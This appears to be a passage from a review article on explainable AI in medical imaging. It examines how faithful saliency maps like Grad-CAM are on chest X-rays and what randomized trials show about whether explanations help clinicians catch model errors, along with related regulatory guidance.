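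Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate. Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small, long or irregular, and it also fell further behind the radiologists on them. The researchers suspect that its coarse grid is the cause, since each of the 14 × 14 cells covers a square about 140 pixels wide on a full-size X-ray. Good detection didn't guarantee a good map. The network detected pacemakers, tubes and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of its map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

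Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, and more than twice as high for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). This may be due more to the small size of the radiologists' outlines than to Grad-CAM's accuracy. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that the three radiologists typically drew areas only 68% as large as the reference areas. Even if such an outline lay entirely inside the reference, its overlap could not exceed 0.68.

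These scores depend on both the network's skill and the map's faithfulness. Leaving chance aside, a hit occurs only when the network used the diseased area and the map shows what the network used. If the network uses the diseased area in 70% of cases and the map is faithful in 80%, independently, the hit rate is 56%. A perfectly faithful map of a network that used the diseased area in 56% of cases would have the same hit rate. The CheXlocalize paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether the network or the attribution method caused the poor results.

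Even a good score may mean little, because many findings appear in predictable places. Qiu drew a box around the highlighted area in each map and compared it with control boxes of the same size placed elsewhere. In one set of X-rays, a box fixed at the centre of the image counted as correct for every enlarged heart. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's boxes had an average accuracy of 0.598, compared with 0.606 for the best-placed controls, and clearly beat the controls for only two of eight findings. With a stricter measure of overlap, Grad-CAM clearly beat them for three of ten. The radiologists' boxes beat their own controls for four to seven of the seven or eight findings tested, so the test could be passed. Arun and colleagues had similarly found that an average of all marked areas located disease better than most heat maps.

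### Plausible maps of wrong predictions

In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) conclude that a heat map's overlap with a radiologist's box is not evidence of a correct diagnosis, though a doctor may take it as a sign of one. They examined 1,528 integrated gradients maps from three networks. When a network named the wrong disease, its map still concentrated on real abnormalities more than chance would predict. In 51.4% of the findings that one network missed, including every enlarged heart, its map highlighted the relevant area anyway.

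Such maps may well be faithful. A network can respond to a cloudy area and classify it as pneumonia when it is a tumour, and a faithful map would then highlight the tumour. The map shows which area the network used, but the error is in how the network interpreted that area.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each saliency map, they divided the share of attribution that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If 90% of the attribution falls on a chest that fills 60% of the image, the result is 1.5.

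The table gives the AUC for how well this measure separated the convolutional network's correct alarms from its false ones. It also gives the AUC for the network's confidence, meaning how far its score exceeded the alarm threshold.

| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The maps helped only in Hanoi, and they helped less than the network's confidence did. Chapagai and colleagues then built an error detector at the NIH from the network's confidence and how much its score changed when they mirrored the image. Adding the map measure made this detector slightly worse in Hanoi. Alarms with more attribution on the chest were slightly more likely to be false at the NIH but more likely to be correct in Hanoi. Much of this reversal probably came from the network flagging a different mix of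 diseases at each hospital.

The measure is crude because it counts attribution anywhere on the chest as plausible. A radiologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong part of the lung, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test this with readers. Inspecting the X-ray isn't a reliable safeguard either, since the two doctors failed to pick out subtly altered images.

### Diagnoses with and without explanations

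*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. For this randomised experiment, the researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' breathing failure. After two cases without AI, participants saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw image explanations. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table gives the change from this baseline in percentage points.

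| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2; the table's figures are rounded). The experiment therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would have offset less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost because of the biased model.

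The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues had a similar result. A faithful explanation is not enough if users don't recognise what it reveals.

Other studies have tested explanations of models that were usually right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons saw the maps last and could have improved with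 practice.

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with a more favourable result. In it, 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Annotations made participants less likely to ignore correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult cases with bleeding.

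*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives effect sizes from the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 81% of the time. But the odds ratio combines the benefit of a correct prediction with that of the annotations, and it leaves out the 20% of cases in which the advice was wrong.

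Gaube and colleagues conclude that ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. This conclusion depends partly on how often the AI was right, and a less accurate model could reverse it. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, someone who ignores 10% of the correct ones makes four mistakes, while someone who follows 30% of the wrong ones makes three.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone (P = 0.013), and the gain did not depend on their experience. In an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, text and highlighted regions increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, though more trust is useful only if the system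 is reliable.

### Persuasive text

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave participants a model's prediction either alone or with a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text from a large language model. In one part, 623 people without medical training judged whether skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. The model was right in 10 of each person's 12 cases. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

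| Explanation | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with no explanation, the text added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for models of different accuracy, text would give better average results than the prediction alone whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. An explanation can therefore improve the average just by persuading people to accept the model's predictions, without helping them spot errors.

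The text was also poor evidence about the classifier. A separate language model wrote the text from the classifier's output, so it could produce a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the classifier mistook a mole for melanoma, and the text described the mole's features as signs of cancer.

In the other part, 153 primary care physicians suggested diagnoses for a wider range of skin diseases. Their first suggestion was correct in 11.5% of cases without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 points. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which covers the version published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They did worst with the language model text, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant.

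Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which they attribute to expertise. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another has followed bad advice without getting a lower score. Medical students relied more on the AI in the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps. When physicians saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points for the language model text.

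*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a better result for written reasoning in radiology. In a randomised experiment with 101 physicians, those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only the model's standard answer. The experiment does not show that the reasoning was faithful, because a physician can check it against the image and benefit from it even if the model reached its answer in another way.

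### Built-in explanations in clinicians' hands

No published experiment appears to have given clinicians both built-in and post-hoc explanations of the same cases. The closest experiment, in 2022, compared two formats that resemble them. Each of 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Some saw a box around the important area, much as a heat map might highlight it. Others saw a typical X-ray with the same diagnosis, a simplified version of what a prototype network displays.

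| Advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes led to better diagnoses when the advice was correct, but made no statistically significant difference when it was wrong. Physicians also accepted advice with boxes more quickly, whether or not it was right. But three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so the experiment compares ways of presenting advice and cannot show whether explanations from a model's own computation are more useful.

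In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues used a working prototype-based model. Ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions without the prototypes reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, so a large improvement did not require an explanation. The experiment did not test post-hoc explanations.

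A B-cos network would allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can explain the same prediction with either its built-in map or Grad-CAM. Two groups of clinicians would see the same diagnosis and confidence, and only the explanation would differ. The cases would need to include enough wrong predictions to show whether either map helps clinicians reject them.

### What regulators ask for

Jabbour and colleagues note that regulatory guidance had called for explanations to limit the harm from model errors, but their experiment did not find this benefit. The framework by Lago and colleagues would require more evidence than the presence of an explanation. All four authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the framework is a research proposal, not a set of FDA requirements.

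They demonstrated it on 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion in a known position. They compared two methods related to Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM removes parts of the network to see how much each contributes, and Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern from the feature maps.

| Criterion | What it measures | Test on the mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether similar images get similar maps | Changing the radiation dose and rotating the image |
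| Plausibility | Whether the map matches the medical evidence | Overlap with the lesion |
| Fidelity | Whether the map reflects how the model works | Randomising layers and masking the brightest area |
| Usefulness | Whether the map helps clinicians with their task | None |

Ablation-CAM scored higher than Eigen-CAM for both plausibility and fidelity. However, one of the paper's examples shows how easily instability can be mistaken for fidelity. Lago and colleagues masked the brightest area of a map and ran the model again. The prediction stayed the same but the map changed greatly, which they take as a sign of high fidelity. A deletion test would count the unchanged prediction against the map, because the prediction evidently did not depend on the area the map ranked highest.

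The framework sets no pass mark for any criterion and leaves developers to justify thresholds for each use. It also proposes that they report the results and the method's known failures on a standard card. This would let a hospital see whether anyone had tested fidelity.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. In the same year, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles recommending that manufacturers of medical devices with machine learning communicate a device's logic when that information is available. Neither text requires a manufacturer to show that a heat map is faithful to the model.
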